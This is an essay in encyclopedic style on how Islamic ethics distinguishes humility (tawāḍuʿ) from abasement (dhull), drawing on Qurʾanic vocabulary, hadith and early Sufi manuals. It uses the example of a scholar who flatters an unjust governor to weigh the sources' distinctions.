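# Humility (tawāḍuʿ) and abasement (dhull) in Islamic ethics

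## What the words mean in Arabic, the Qurʾan and the hadith

Humility, usually called tawāḍuʿ in Arabic, is one of the central virtues of Islamic ethics. Muslim moralists contrast it with pride (kibr), which is thinking oneself above other people, and with a blameworthy self-lowering that they call madhalla or, in many contexts, dhull. For centuries, ascetics, philosophers and theologians drew on the Qurʾan, which Muslims hold to be the word of God, and the hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Al-Ghazālī (d. 1111), the best known of these writers, described humility as a mean between the two faults. Modern scholars have been slower to study humility, and Khalil (2020), in *Humility in Islamic Contemplative Ethics*, found next to nothing on the subject in English and no article on it in either the Encyclopaedia of Islam or the Encyclopaedia of the Qurʾān.

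A scholar is sitting with his students when a poor man comes in. The scholar stands, gives the man his own seat and listens with lowered eyes. An hour later the governor comes in. The scholar again stands, gives up his seat and lowers his eyes, but he also praises a ruling of the governor's that he knows to be unjust. The two welcomes would look much alike to an onlooker. Most Muslim moralists would admire the first and condemn the second, but it is harder to say why. The reason could be the visitor's rank, the false praise, what the scholar hopes to get, or how free he was to behave otherwise.

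### The vocabulary of lowness

The main Qurʾanic word for humility is khushūʿ. Its root, kh-sh-ʿ, relates to being low or submissive, and a related noun means barren ground, or low land with dry plants on it. Khalil compares the English word "humility", which comes through the Latin humilis ("low") from humus ("soil"). Forms of the root occur seventeen times in the Qurʾan. Seven of them describe a virtue of believers, such as being humble in prayer (Q 23:2). In another verse, if God had sent the Qurʾan down on a mountain, the mountain would have been khāshiʿ and split apart (Q 59:21). Five verses apply the word to the damned in the next world. Khushūʿ is awe before God, and whether it is to a person's credit depends partly on when he begins to feel it.

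Tawāḍuʿ comes from a different root, w-ḍ-ʿ, which means to put down, to place or to flatten. The root occurs 26 times in the Qurʾan, but never in the sense of humility. WikiShia's *Humility*, an article in a Shia online encyclopedia, also notes that tawāḍuʿ is not a Qurʾanic word. It became a moral term through the hadith, in which the Prophet promises that God will raise whoever humbles himself before Him. The Prophet also tells Muslims to be humble so that none of them boasts over another or looks at another with contempt. This instruction matters for the scholar and his visitors because tawāḍuʿ explicitly covers how people treat each other, whereas khushūʿ, as the Qurʾan and hadith use it, is a state before God.

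Later writers did not consistently distinguish khushūʿ from tawāḍuʿ. Al-Jurjānī, who compiled a book of definitions before his death in 1413, gave the two words the same meaning. Abū Khalaf al-Ṭabarī, an eleventh-century Sufi (one of the mystics and ascetics of Islam), treated khushūʿ as inward and tawāḍuʿ as outward. His division fits most of the literature reasonably well, though many authors ignore it.

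Muslim writers also often explain tawāḍuʿ by its grammatical form. Arabic forms words by fitting the consonants of a root into fixed patterns, and a pattern often adds a shade of meaning. Tawāḍuʿ belongs to the pattern tafāʿul. The fourteenth-century Sufi Ibn ʿAbbād of Ronda, whom Khalil cites, traced the word to ḍaʿa, "lowliness", and observed that most words of this pattern involve displaying a quality. Ali Gomaa, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, gives a parallel in *التواضع عنوان الإيمان* ("Humility, the Mark of Faith"). The verb taghāfala, from the same pattern, means to pretend not to have noticed something. By analogy, someone who practises tawāḍuʿ has a rank but sets it aside and acts as if he were low.

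The argument from grammar is limited, because a pattern that can mean "to display a quality one does not have" fits a hypocrite as well as a great man who sets his greatness aside. The thirteenth-century commentator al-Qurṭubī wrote that a man who shows more khushūʿ than he has in his heart is only showing hypocrisy. Gomaa rules this out by defining humility as showing simplicity and being fair to oneself, so that a person neither claims what is not his nor fouls himself with madhalla. His definition may well be right, but it is an ethical claim rather than a grammatical one.

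Dhull, abasement, comes from the root dh-l-l. Shhadat, Eazolli and colleagues (2025) survey the dictionaries in *The meaning of the root (THALALA)* and trace the root's many senses back to submission and softness. Its opposite is ʿizz or ʿizza, might or honour, which the old lexicographers connected with ʿazāz, hard ground. The contrast between honour and abasement thus begins as a contrast between hard and soft ground. A docile animal is dhalūl, and Arabic speakers use the same root for a path worn smooth by many feet. Ibn Durustawayh, a grammarian, held that dhalūl (a tame animal) and dhalīl (an abject man) share one basic meaning, and that Arabic keeps separate forms only to distinguish people from animals.

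Medieval scholars tried to distinguish further senses of the word by its vowel. According to al-Rāghib al-Iṣfahānī (d. 1108), who wrote the standard dictionary of Qurʾanic terms, dhull with a u results from compulsion, while dhill with an i is the tractability of a creature that used to be difficult. The distinction is useful, but usage was looser. Farid's *Dictionary of The Holy Quran* lists meanings for dhull from disgrace and weakness to gentleness and mercy. In its negative senses, the word came close to fear. The Berlin academy's Graeco-Arabic *Glossary* records that a translator rendered the Greek deilia, cowardice, with three Arabic nouns together, two meaning fright and the third dhull.

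### Who could have done otherwise?

Abū Hilāl al-ʿAskarī, a tenth-century lexicographer, made the sharpest attempt to separate humility from abasement by meaning alone. Chaudhary (1985), in *al-Furūq fī al-lughah by Abū Hilāl al-ʻAskarī*, describes his book al-Furūq as a thesaurus of distinctions between "assumed synonyms". Tawāḍuʿ and tadhallul (lowering oneself, from the root of dhull) were an obvious pair for him to tackle. Ibn Manẓūr, whose Lisān al-ʿarab is the most famous of the classical dictionaries, uses tadhallul to explain tawāḍuʿ.

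Al-ʿAskarī distinguishes abasement from humility in terms of power. A person who abases himself shows that he is unable to resist whoever stands before him; the anonymous notes *Definition of Ḏhull (Humiliation)* quote him for this. A humble person treats someone as though that person had power over him, whether or not that is true. WikiShia draws the same contrast, between competence and incapacity, and gives the example of a man who is humble towards his own servants. One would hardly say that he abases himself before them, because he is able to resist them and everybody knows it.

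He reasons the same way in an entry on refusal and dislike, preserved in al-Askari and al-Jazairi's *Dictionary of Linguistic Differences*. A man may dislike a thing he has no power to refuse, he writes. He then explains an old Arab greeting to kings, "you have refused the curse", as praise for a king whose fine conduct keeps him from being cursed. "Refused" can't just mean "disliked" here, because everyone dislikes curses and it would be no compliment to say so.

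By al-ʿAskarī's test, the scholar's courtesy to the poor man is clearly tawāḍuʿ, because he could have stayed in his seat and lost nothing. The governor can ruin him, and bowing low to the governor looks like an admission of that. But nobody forced the scholar to praise the unjust ruling. He could have offered the seat and kept quiet. The flattery is surely worse than the bow, so powerlessness cannot be all that is wrong with it. A prisoner whom soldiers push to his knees also displays his inability to resist, yet no one blames him. Al-ʿAskarī distinguished the words well, but a moralist needs a further criterion to judge the conduct.

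The most likely candidate is the motive. In its Friday sermon *Kerendahan hati seorang Muslim* (2025), Singapore's Islamic council, Muis, told congregations that true humility does not mean deliberately lowering one's dignity or bowing to people to get some benefit from them. Its example of a humble person is someone with position, influence, wealth or seniority who does not feel superior to others. Such a person has the power to act otherwise, as al-ʿAskarī required. The council's added point about benefit also rules out the scholar's flattery, which al-ʿAskarī's test does not.

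Al-ʿAskarī's contrast may also explain why pious authors were happy to use the harsh word dhull for a believer's attitude to God. No one can resist God, so a believer who displays his inability to do so is showing his true position and gives up no standing he really had. The fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Rajab used the word in the title of a treatise praising this attitude, *Humiliation and Humbleness Before the Mighty Compeller* (2003), where "humiliation" translates dhull.

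### Dhull in the Qurʾan

The root dh-l-l occurs 24 times in the Qurʾan, in ten forms. The University of Leeds's *Quran Dictionary* lists them all with their contexts. The occurrences are grouped by sense below.

| Sense | Uses | Verses |
|---|---|---|
| Humiliation or disgrace | 14 | 2:61, 3:26, 3:112, 7:152, 10:26, 10:27, 20:134, 27:34, 27:37, 42:45, 58:20, 63:8, 68:43, 70:44 |
| Tameness or ease of use, in animals, land, paths and fruit | 6 | 2:71, 16:69, 36:72, 67:15, 76:14 (twice) |
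| Tenderness towards parents or fellow believers | 2 | 5:54, 17:24 |
| Weakness in battle | 1 | 3:123 |
| Weakness that God does not have | 1 | 17:111 |

The sorting involves some judgment, but dhull clearly has a mostly bad sense. The form dhilla, which accounts for seven of the 24, never has a good one. It is a punishment or, in Q 10:26, a disgrace from which God will spare those who do good. In Q 2:61 God strikes disobedient Israelites with dhilla and misery, and in Q 7:152 dhilla awaits the worshippers of the golden calf. The two favourable verses are exceptions, and commentators spent a good deal of effort on them.

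One concerns parents. God tells the believer to "lower to them the wing of dhull, out of mercy" (Q 17:24). Al-Rāghib paraphrased this as an instruction to behave towards them like a man whom they have overpowered. Some reciters read dhill instead of dhull, which he took to mean being gentle and letting oneself be led. Zilio-Grandi's *The Virtues of the Good Muslim* (2025) compares how two of the great commentators read the verse. Al-Ṭabarī (d. 923) stressed obedience, meaning that a good Muslim should not oppose his parents' wishes. He limited the duty to parents who are themselves believers, and he reported that for this reason some scholars thought a later revelation had cancelled the verse. Al-Zamakhsharī (d. 1144) stressed tenderness. On his reading, parents in old age need the children who once needed them, and no child can ever fully repay their care. In one story he tells, a man asks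 the Prophet whether he has done his duty by looking after his aged parents as they once looked after him. The Prophet says he has not, because they cared for him while waiting for him to live, and he is caring for them while waiting for them to die.

Al-Zamakhsharī's reading fits the situation better, because the grown child is now stronger than his parents but behaves as if he were not. This is very nearly what al-ʿAskarī meant by tawāḍuʿ, although the Qurʾanic word is dhull.

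The other favourable verse describes a people whom God loves as "adhilla towards the believers, aʿizza towards the unbelievers" (Q 5:54). Adhilla is the plural of dhalīl, the ordinary word for an abject person, and the commentators whom Shhadat and colleagues collect were uneasy about it. Ibn ʿAbbās, a cousin of the Prophet and an early authority on the Qurʾan, explained it as "merciful". Al-Samīn al-Ḥalabī wrote that it means people who incline to others with affection, not the weak and degraded. Al-Qurṭubī went furthest, deriving the word from the term for a tame riding animal and denying that it had anything to do with dhull.

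That denial is hard to accept as a point about language, since the words used of the animal and the man share a root. Q 27:34 makes it harder still, because the same two words occur there as a pair. The Queen of Sheba, weighing how to answer King Solomon, observes that when kings enter a town they ruin it and turn the aʿizza of its people into adhilla. Al-Ṭabarī understood her to mean that conquerors enslave free men. Al-Shawkānī, a Yemeni scholar of the early nineteenth century, took her to mean that they strip the nobles of rank so that everyone will fear the new ruler. In the queen's example an army replaces honour with lowness, whereas the people whom God loves in Q 5:54 have both at once and choose whom to show each. Al-Qurṭubī was right that Q 5:54 describes nothing degrading, but that is because these people lower themselves, not because of the word used.

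Q 68:43, a verse about the Last Day, supports this. The damned stand with lowered eyes (khāshiʿa, the adjective from khushūʿ), covered by dhilla, and the verse ends with a reminder that they had been called to prostrate themselves while they were sound. They refused to bow when they had the choice, and being brought low now earns them nothing. This is perhaps the Qurʾan's most explicit distinction between chosen and enforced lowness.

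In Q 17:111, believers praise God as having "no protector out of dhull". Farid explains that God has no weakness that would require a helper. Dhull here is therefore the condition of someone who needs a patron to be safe, which Arabs living under tribal protection would have understood. In Q 63:8, some hypocrites boast that when they return to Medina the mightier party will drive out the lowlier (al-adhall), meaning the Muslims. The reply is that might (ʿizza) belongs to God, to His Messenger and to the believers. Read with Q 3:26, where God raises and abases whom He wills, this means that a believer's dignity is real but comes from God. A governor did not give it and cannot add to it, which is one reason moralists considered flattering governors foolish as well as wrong.

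### Iblīs, Pharaoh and the servant of God

The Qurʾan's two great examples of pride are Iblīs, the Satan of the Islamic creation story, and Pharaoh. When God commands the angels to bow down before Adam, all do so except Iblīs, who refuses out of pride (Q 2:34). Asked why, he answers that he is better than Adam, because God made him from fire and Adam from clay (Q 7:12). Pharaoh tells his people, "I am your lord most high" (Q 79:24). Khalil reports that Muslims are advised to lower their voices when they recite these words.

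Pharaoh claims God's place, whereas Iblīs refuses to lower himself before a creature he thinks inferior, even when God tells him to. Iblīs does not claim to be God, and according to some traditions he had worshipped God since long before human beings existed. So in the Islamic account, the original sin of pride was a failure of humility towards another creature as much as towards God. Maybudī, a Persian commentator of the early twelfth century, thought this pride explained why Iblīs fared so much worse than Adam, who had also disobeyed. He held that Adam's sin came from appetite and could be pardoned, while a sin of pride involves the loss of faith itself.

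Whether a person is humble or proud has little to do with rank. Ibn Rajab's *Humiliation and Humbleness Before the Mighty Compeller* includes a report in which a man walking with the Prophet tells a woman to make way. She answers that he can go round her to the right or the left. The Prophet says to let her be, for she is overbearing. When his companions protest that she is only a poor woman, he replies, "That is in her heart." Ibn Rajab then quotes al-Ḥasan al-Baṣrī (d. 728), an early preacher, on people who put humility into their clothes but keep pride in their hearts, and who are prouder of their woollen tunics than a king is of his throne. The Prophet said that pride lay in scorn for the truth, not in wearing a good robe and good sandals.

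Humility rests on servanthood, ʿubūdiyya, the condition of being God's servant or slave (ʿabd). In *Humility, Self-Naughting, and Self-Transcendence*, Khalil (2025) describes the two as inseparable for Muslims. This is partly because God exists of Himself, while a human being depends on God for everything, including existence. It follows, Khalil writes in an encyclopedia article, *Ethics in Islam*, that to assume power and lordship before God is to set oneself up as His rival. Another Qurʾanic word for humility, ḍarāʿa, also conveys this dependence. Its root is related to the word for an udder, and it suggests a young animal that cannot feed itself and presses against its mother.

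Servanthood also explains why humility, unlike many other Islamic virtues, has no model in God. Believers learn patience, mercy and forgiveness from a God who is patient, merciful and forgiving, but no divine name corresponds to khushūʿ. The Andalusian mystic Ibn al-ʿArabī (d. 1240) wrote that khushūʿ belongs to created beings and has no way into the divine, and Khalil extends the point to tawāḍuʿ. Muslims on the whole cannot call God humble, whereas Christians can because they believe that God became man and suffered humiliation.

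Humility is a slave's virtue, but it is usually said to make people less slavish towards one another, because they are all slaves of God. The governor is God's slave too, so the scholar does not owe him what he owes God. Khalil adds that God has "honoured the children of Adam" (Q 17:70) and made human beings His deputies on earth, so a person who degrades himself betrays an honour that God gave him. This is a good theological answer to the worry that humility makes people slavish, but it does not stop anyone from obeying a tyrant in the belief that God put him in power, and it depends heavily on the appeal to human honour.

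### A servant and not a king

The Prophet's life was the model for humility. According to one hadith, God let him choose whether to be a messenger and a slave or a prophet and a king. He looked to the angel Gabriel for advice, Gabriel told him to humble himself before his Lord, and he chose to be a messenger and a slave.

The offer of kingship matters to the story because humility means more in someone who could have had power. Khalil makes the same observation about the Prophet's career. In Mecca, where he was scorned, circumstances may have forced humility on him, but he remained humble in Medina, when he ruled much of Arabia. During those years a Bedouin who came before him began to tremble, and the Prophet told him to be at ease, saying that he was no king, only the son of a woman of Quraysh who used to eat dried meat.

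A companion, Abū Saʿīd al-Khudrī, left a longer description, which the eleventh-century Sufi al-Qushayrī preserved in his handbook. The Prophet fed his donkey, swept the house, mended his sandals and milked the ewe. He ate with his servant, and took over some of the work when the servant was tired. He carried his shopping home from the market without embarrassment, shook hands with rich and poor, and was the first to greet people. Abū Saʿīd then describes him as humble (mutawāḍiʿ) "without abasement" (madhalla), the phrase that later writers repeat most often.

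Abū Saʿīd did not explain what he meant by madhalla, so the reader has to infer it from the list. Almost everything on it is a chore or courtesy that a man of standing could have left to others. The Prophet does these things without wanting anything from the people he serves, and he treats the rich no better than the poor. The scholar's welcome for the poor man would fit this portrait. Abū Saʿīd felt he had to add the phrase, so he must have expected some of his hearers to see a loss of dignity in a ruler sweeping his own floor.

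### "The believer does not humiliate himself"

People who argue against self-abasement usually cite a saying of the Prophet: "The believer does not humiliate himself." Khalil opens his article with it and pairs it with another famous hadith, in which the Prophet calls a word of truth before a tyrant the noblest form of jihād (struggle in God's cause). The saying as most people know it is only half of what the early collections contain.

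An answer on a Hanafi legal website, *A believer does not humiliate himself*, compares the popular wording with the recorded one. In the ninth-century collections of al-Tirmidhī and Ibn Māja, the Prophet says that it is not fitting for a believer to humiliate himself. His companions ask how a man would humiliate himself, and the Prophet answers that he does so by exposing himself to a trial greater than he can bear.

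Scholars disagree about how reliable the report is. Hadith Unlocked's *Tribulations* shows that al-Tirmidhī graded it ḥasan gharīb (fair, but with a narrow line of transmission) and gives the full chain of narrators, from Muḥammad ibn Bashshār back to the companion Ḥudhayfa. Ibn Māja's *كتاب الفتن* ("Book of Trials") has the same chain, so the two collections are not independent evidence. The modern publisher Darussalam grades Ibn Māja's version weak. Al-Albānī, a well-known twentieth-century hadith critic, included the saying in his series of sound hadiths, where it appears as *Hadith 2298* in one online edition. But when the same text appears in a medieval anthology, under *كتاب الدعوات* ("Book of Supplications"), his verdict is that he had not finished studying it. Hadith Unlocked also has a parallel version from the tenth-century collector al-Ṭabarānī, with the same question and answer.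 This is respectable support for a piece of moral advice, but it would be rash to base a whole doctrine of dignity on it.

On its own, the first sentence of the saying sounds like a rule about demeanour that forbids cringing, but with the answer attached it sounds like a rule about prudence, against taking on more than one can handle. The early compilers clearly understood it in the second way. Al-Tirmidhī's chapter title is about not taking on a trial one is unable to bear. Ibn Māja filed the report under a verse that begins "Take care of your own selves" (Q 5:105), in his section on civil strife. Neither of them put it among the hadiths on humility and pride.

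Caution can, however, protect a person's dignity. Suppose a man who cannot endure much denounces a tyrant in public. Soldiers take him away, and after three days in a cell he recants, begs for his life and gives them the names of his friends. He set out to be brave and has ended in the state that the word dhull describes. On this understanding, the Prophet's answer describes a common way of being humiliated, to which people of principle are especially likely to fall victim. Shhadat and colleagues quote a similar saying, known to the lexicographers, that a little dhill does more to preserve one's family and property.

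Still, this counsel is easy to abuse, because anyone who prefers to stay silent can claim that the trial is too heavy for him. The hadith on the word of truth before a tyrant favours confronting oppressors. So does the next report in *Jami' al-Tirmidhi*, in which the Prophet tells his followers to help their brother whether he is oppressor or oppressed, and explains that one helps an oppressor by stopping him. The two kinds of advice are compatible if the duty to speak depends on what a given person can bear. Khalil reaches roughly this conclusion, although he quotes only the short form of the saying. He writes that many Sufi masters called on those with courage and strength of bearing to stand up to tyrants, as long as the harm did not outweigh the good. Someone who has no way out should practise patience, like Āsiya, Pharaoh's believing wife in the Qurʾan (Q 66:11), and should not convince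 himself that his degradation is piety.

The full text of the saying makes the scholar's position before the governor easier to judge. If prison would break him, he has no obligation to denounce the unjust ruling immediately, and keeping quiet does not abase him. The saying does not excuse him for praising the ruling, because silence would have kept him just as safe. Sufi teachers soon went further and recommended a show of pride towards the rich. A few lines below the hadith on self-humiliation, al-Tirmidhī includes a simpler precaution, a warning about the man who "comes to the door of the Sultan".

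## Sufi teachers on true and false humility, 9th to 11th centuries

Al-Muḥāsibī (d. 857), a mystic of Baghdad, approached humility through its opposite, pride. His best-known work, the Riʿāya, is a guide to what people owe God, much of it written as a pupil's questions and a teacher's answers. Al-Ghazālī reused whole passages of it two and a half centuries later. Janssens's *L'exposé de la réprobation dans l'Ihyā' d'al-Ghazālī* shows this for the chapters on ostentation. In the part on pride, *The Book of Kibr*, al-Muḥāsibī considers what sort of being could be entitled to pride.

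Al-Muḥāsibī argues that pride could suit only a being whom illness, dirt, death and punishment could never touch. It cannot suit a human being, who is an owned slave, because the humility of servitude is the opposite of pride. He adds that this slave has a lowly origin, falls ill, has disobeyed his master, and will die and face a reckoning. These facts make the point harder to ignore, but the argument doesn't depend on them, since a healthy slave who had never disobeyed would still be a slave.

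A humble person therefore does not need to underestimate his own abilities. Al-Muḥāsibī thinks a scholar should not look down on his neighbours even if he knows for certain that God has raised him above them by his learning, because God lowers the proud and the scholar could lose his rank. He also tells of a powerful man who used to ride past people without looking at them, until Abū Hurayra, a companion of the Prophet, seized his bridle. Without disputing the man's importance, Abū Hurayra asked him why he claimed something that is fitting only for God.

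### Knowing one's place and acting on it

Al-Muḥāsibī adopts the Prophet's definition of pride as scorn for the truth and contempt for people. Elsewhere in *The Book of Kibr* he distinguishes pride from conceit (ʿujb). A man who admires his own good works and forgets God is conceited, even if he never compares himself with anyone. Once he concludes that other people are worse than he is, he is also proud. Al-Muḥāsibī says that conceit about worldly things can also exist without pride, but rarely does.

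Ancestry, beauty, strength, money and a large following can make people proud. Learning and worship worry him more, because people respect them more. He repeats an older comparison of knowledge to rain, which makes sweet fruit sweeter and bitter fruit more bitter. In one of his stories, a famous worshipper among the Israelites has a cloud that gives him shade. Another man sits down beside him, hoping that God will have mercy on him for it. The worshipper thinks this beneath him and tells the man to go away. God then tells the prophet of the time that both must begin their works again, because He has forgiven the visitor and cancelled all that the worshipper had done.

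In *The Book of 'Ujb*, the part of the Riʿāya on conceit, al-Muḥāsibī writes that self-knowledge reduces pride, vanity and contempt for others. When the pupil asks whether it is enough to reflect on one's smallness until one no longer feels superior to anyone, the teacher says no, because a person can sincerely resolve to be humble while the argument is fresh and forget that resolve as soon as something tests him. He should therefore look at what he does when someone rightly corrects him, when a slave or a poor man invites him to a meal, or when the only honest work available is menial. ʿAbd Allāh ibn Salām, an early Muslim, carried a bundle of firewood although he had sons and servants to do it, explaining that he wanted to find out whether his soul was telling the truth.

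A person can fail these tests without being proud. Al-Muḥāsibī describes a man who refuses a correction only because he does not want people to say that the other man corrected him, though he may think the other man better than himself. Another man knows that his family is obscure but claims descent from the Prophet's family. He thinks himself lowly but cannot bear for others to think so. Al-Muḥāsibī calls this ostentation (riyāʾ), acting for the sake of what people will think. Both men have a low opinion of themselves but are still not humble, so humility must require something more.

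Ostentation can also take the form of humility. At the end of *The Book of Riya'*, al-Muḥāsibī observes that people talk more piously and show more khushūʿ in front of the rich than the poor, either from greed or because worldly things impress them. This suggests checking whether the scholar treated his two visitors alike. He lowered his eyes before both the poor man and the governor, but he praised only the governor, so only the praise fails the check.

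### What a Sufi manual is

Several Sufis of the tenth and eleventh centuries wrote manuals that set out Sufi teachings and vocabulary topic by topic. A typical manual has short chapters on repentance, poverty, fear, trust in God and similar qualities, which Sufis regarded as "stations" on the path to God. In *The Doctrine of the Sufis*, written before the end of the tenth century, al-Kalābādhī promises to be brief and to report only sayings that are easy to understand. His chapter on humility has five sayings in less than half a page. In one, al-Junayd (d. 910), the leading Sufi of Baghdad, says that humility is "lowering the wing", the image that the Qurʾan uses for kindness to parents. In another, an unnamed Sufi counts shouldering the burdens of religious people as part of humility.

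The chapter in *Al-Qushayri's Epistle on Sufism* is much longer. Al-Qushayrī (d. 1072) begins with a verse on believers who are humble in their prayers (Q 23:1–2). He then gives hadiths and stories about the Prophet, followed by dozens of sayings and anecdotes from caliphs, ascetics and Sufi masters. Khalil describes this order as customary in the early manuals. Al-Qushayrī often names the chain of people who passed a saying down to him, as hadith scholars did. He treats khushūʿ ("humility" in Alexander Knysh's translation) and tawāḍuʿ ("modesty") together. A third author, al-Kharkūshī (d. 1015 or 1016), preserved several sayings on humility that Khalil quotes.

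These writers compiled sayings far more than they argued, and they sometimes attributed the same saying to different people. Al-Kalābādhī credits a Sufi called Ruwaym with defining tawāḍuʿ as the abasement of the heart before the One who knows the unseen, whereas al-Qushayrī gives nearly the same words to al-Junayd, as a definition of khushūʿ. Such material is therefore a poor basis for reconstructing one man's theory of humility. The writers also often place sayings that seem to conflict a few lines apart without comment, leaving readers to work out how they fit together.

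### The marks of true humility

ʿAbdallāh al-Rāzī, a tenth-century Sufi, defined humility as refusing to make distinctions in service. A sixteenth-century commentator, al-Anṣārī, explained that this means serving slave and free, rich and poor, high and low. Someone who helps only people he admires or hopes to get something from is therefore not humble. Ḥamdūn al-Qaṣṣār, another of al-Qushayrī's authorities, held that a humble person considers nobody to be in need of him, in this world or the next. Someone who helps everybody but thinks they could not manage without him is therefore not humble either.

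Al-Qushayrī tells how the caliph ʿUmar b. ʿAbd al-ʿAzīz was writing one night when his lamp began to go out. His guest offered to see to it, and then to wake the slave, but ʿUmar refused both offers and fetched the oil himself. When the guest expressed amazement, ʿUmar replied that he had gone as ʿUmar and come back as ʿUmar. The story is perhaps the chapter's clearest example of lowering oneself without madhalla (abasement), since ʿUmar lost nothing by doing a servant's job.

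Al-Fuḍayl b. ʿIyāḍ (d. 803), an early ascetic, gave another mark of humility when he said that it means submitting to the truth and accepting it from whoever speaks it. This is the reverse of the Prophet's definition of pride, and it condemns anyone who ignores a sound correction because it came from a servant or a child. It also counts against flattery, although al-Fuḍayl does not mention flattery here. If a true statement deserves acceptance whoever makes it, a speaker's rank is no reason to accept a false one. A scholar who praises a governor's unjust ruling therefore defers to the governor at the expense of the truth. Al-Fuḍayl also criticized religious men at court, saying that God's Qurʾan-reciters are humble and that those of the courts are haughty.

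Al-Qushayrī lists as a related sign that a humble person stays calm when others provoke, contradict or reject him. Khalil takes this as advice to avoid quarrels, since people often argue for the pleasure of making someone else give in. A person can, however, take a contradiction calmly and still think it is wrong.

Humble people also allow that others may be better than they are. Abū Sulaymān al-Dārānī (d. 830), whom al-Kharkūshī quotes, said that a humble man recognises that anyone he meets, believer or unbeliever, may turn out to be the better of the two on the Day of Judgement. This attitude leaves no room for contempt and requires no false beliefs. A pious man need not believe that the thief next door is more pious, only that the thief may repent and that his own prayers may have been for show. In a story that Khalil takes from a sixteenth-century author, someone asks al-Junayd whether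 he or a dog is better. Al-Junayd answers that only God knows, since the dog is better if al-Junayd ends up in hell, and al-Junayd is better if he ends up in Paradise.

Other Sufis set a stricter standard for humility. Abū Yazīd al-Bisṭāmī (d. 874) said that a man is humble when he cannot find anyone worse than himself. Al-Fuḍayl once elbowed a friend beside the Kaʿba, the shrine at Mecca, and told him it was a bad thought to imagine that any pilgrim there was worse than the two of them. These sayings are hard to defend as statements of fact. If every humble person is right that nobody is worse than he is, then even a murderer is no worse than any of them. The sayings make more sense as advice to attend to one's own faults, since people know these directly and know the faults of others mostly by report.

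The last mark of humility is that a person shows no more lowness than he feels. In al-Qushayrī's chapter, a Sufi meets a man with lowered gaze and slumped shoulders. He points to his chest and says, "Humility is here," then points to the shoulders and says it is not there. Al-Fuḍayl also disliked seeing more humility in a man's appearance than in his heart. These warnings are aimed at hypocrites, but well-meaning people make the same mistake when they copy the posture before they have the virtue.

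This last mark appears to conflict with al-Muḥāsibī's tests, since he wants people to do humble things that their hearts still resist. Al-Qushayrī tells of the second caliph, ʿUmar b. al-Khaṭṭāb, carrying a waterskin through Medina to a woman's house. When someone asked him about it, ʿUmar said that the obedience of some visiting delegations had made him arrogant and that he meant to break the feeling. He was behaving more humbly than he felt, but he was doing a useful chore and admitted his arrogance, while the man with the slumped shoulders was only looking humble.

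A harder case involves Abū Dharr, a companion of the Prophet, who insulted another companion, the freed slave Bilāl, for his black skin. The Prophet told him that he still had some of the pride of pagan times in his heart. Abū Dharr threw himself to the ground and refused to get up until Bilāl had stepped on his cheek. Al-Muḥāsibī tells a version of the story and explains the gesture as making up for the insult. The posture is degrading by almost any standard, but Abū Dharr chose it, had wronged Bilāl, and had nothing to gain from him. The same can't be said of the ascetics elsewhere in al-Qushayrī's chapter who simply enjoyed humiliation, and their stories are difficult to reconcile with the Prophet's humility "without abasement".

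### Pride towards the rich

Al-Qushayrī's chapter on humility also includes sayings that favour some forms of pride. Yaḥyā b. Muʿādh (d. 872) taught that it is humility to be arrogant towards a man who is arrogant to you because of his wealth. Ibn al-Mubārak said that pride towards the rich and humility towards the poor are both part of humility. Al-Kharkūshī quotes a mystic who defined tawāḍuʿ as "pride before the rich, and self-lowering before the poor". Al-Kharkūshī also includes a report in which the Prophet tells Muslims to be humble towards the humble and proud towards the proud, because this will lower and belittle the proud.

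The mystic's word for "self-lowering" is tadhallul, al-ʿAskarī's term for the conduct of someone who cannot resist. The mystic keeps this harsh word but reverses its use, recommending tadhallul towards people whom anyone could resist and refusing it to those who could reward or punish him.

The sayings also differ in scope. Yaḥyā's, the easiest to defend, covers only a rich man who is already behaving arrogantly because of his money. The report from the Prophet covers all proud people, whatever they are proud of. Ibn al-Mubārak's covers the rich in general, including polite people who seem to have done nothing to deserve arrogance. The Prophet, by contrast, shook hands with rich and poor alike, and al-Qushayrī records that Sufyān al-Thawrī counted a humble rich man among the five greatest souls.

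Arrogance toward a proud person can count as humility because, as Khalil understands it, it is a kind of teaching done out of compassion for him. The report from the Prophet gives a similar reason, that the proud man needs to become humbler, and someone's refusal to bow may help him. Al-Muḥāsibī's remarks on ostentation suggest a further argument. People show the rich extra reverence because they want their money or think too highly of it. A man who expects deference for his wealth is asking others to overvalue it too, and if they defer to him, they encourage that mistake in him and in themselves.

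Yaḥyā's advice seems to conflict with another of his sayings, that pride is repugnant in everyone but especially in the poor, since a poor man is the most likely person to meet a rich man's arrogance. If both sayings are to stand, the pride he recommends must differ in kind from the pride he condemns. Khalil's condition distinguishes them by requiring the recommended pride to stay outward and never enter the heart, because it is poisonous there and because the arrogant man may, even at that moment, stand higher with God. In the moralists' terms, this is takabbur (proud behaviour) without kibr (pride in the heart).

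With this condition, the advice is consistent with al-Dārānī's mark. A poor man can refuse to stand up for a rich man who sneers at him and still allow that the rich man may be the better of the two on the Day of Judgement. His refusal concerns what money entitles a person to, not how God will judge the two men. Al-Fuḍayl's rule about appearances does not forbid the refusal either, since he objected to people who look humbler than they are, and this man looks prouder than he is. Abū Yazīd's stricter standard is harder to reconcile with the advice, because it would be odd for someone who sincerely believes that nobody is worse than himself to teach others a lesson about pride.

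A person can be wrong to act proudly even if he does not feel superior. Al-Muḥāsibī blames a man who thinks himself beneath his enemy but will not greet him or make peace because he bears him a grudge. A poor man who snubs the rich out of resentment is doing much the same, and he can easily tell himself that he is teaching them humility. He could check his motive by asking whether he would be glad to see them improve. If he would rather see them humiliated, he is probably using the lesson as an excuse for his resentment.

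### Noticing one's own humility

Khalil retells a joke about an imam who is so overcome by humility that he falls on his face in the mosque, repeating that he is nothing. The muezzin, who gives the call to prayer, sees him and does the same, and then the janitor joins in. The imam turns to the muezzin and says, "Look who thinks he is nothing!"

The joke illustrates a paradox. As the later Sufi master Ibn ʿAṭāʾ Allāh (d. 1309) put it, whoever affirms humility in himself is really proud. Humility is a high spiritual rank, so claiming it for oneself is pride. Earlier teachers had said much of this. Al-Muḥāsibī compared the believer to a man who has a standing only as long as he does not see it. In a fuller version of Abū Yazīd's saying, the humble man sees no station or state in himself. Al-Shiblī (d. 946), a Sufi of Baghdad, once asked a man what he was. The man answered that he was the dot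 under the letter bāʾ, a mark that has no standing of its own. Al-Shiblī accepted him on condition that he never claim a station. Yet al-Qushayrī also quotes al-Shiblī's boast that his own humility made that of the Jews look trifling.

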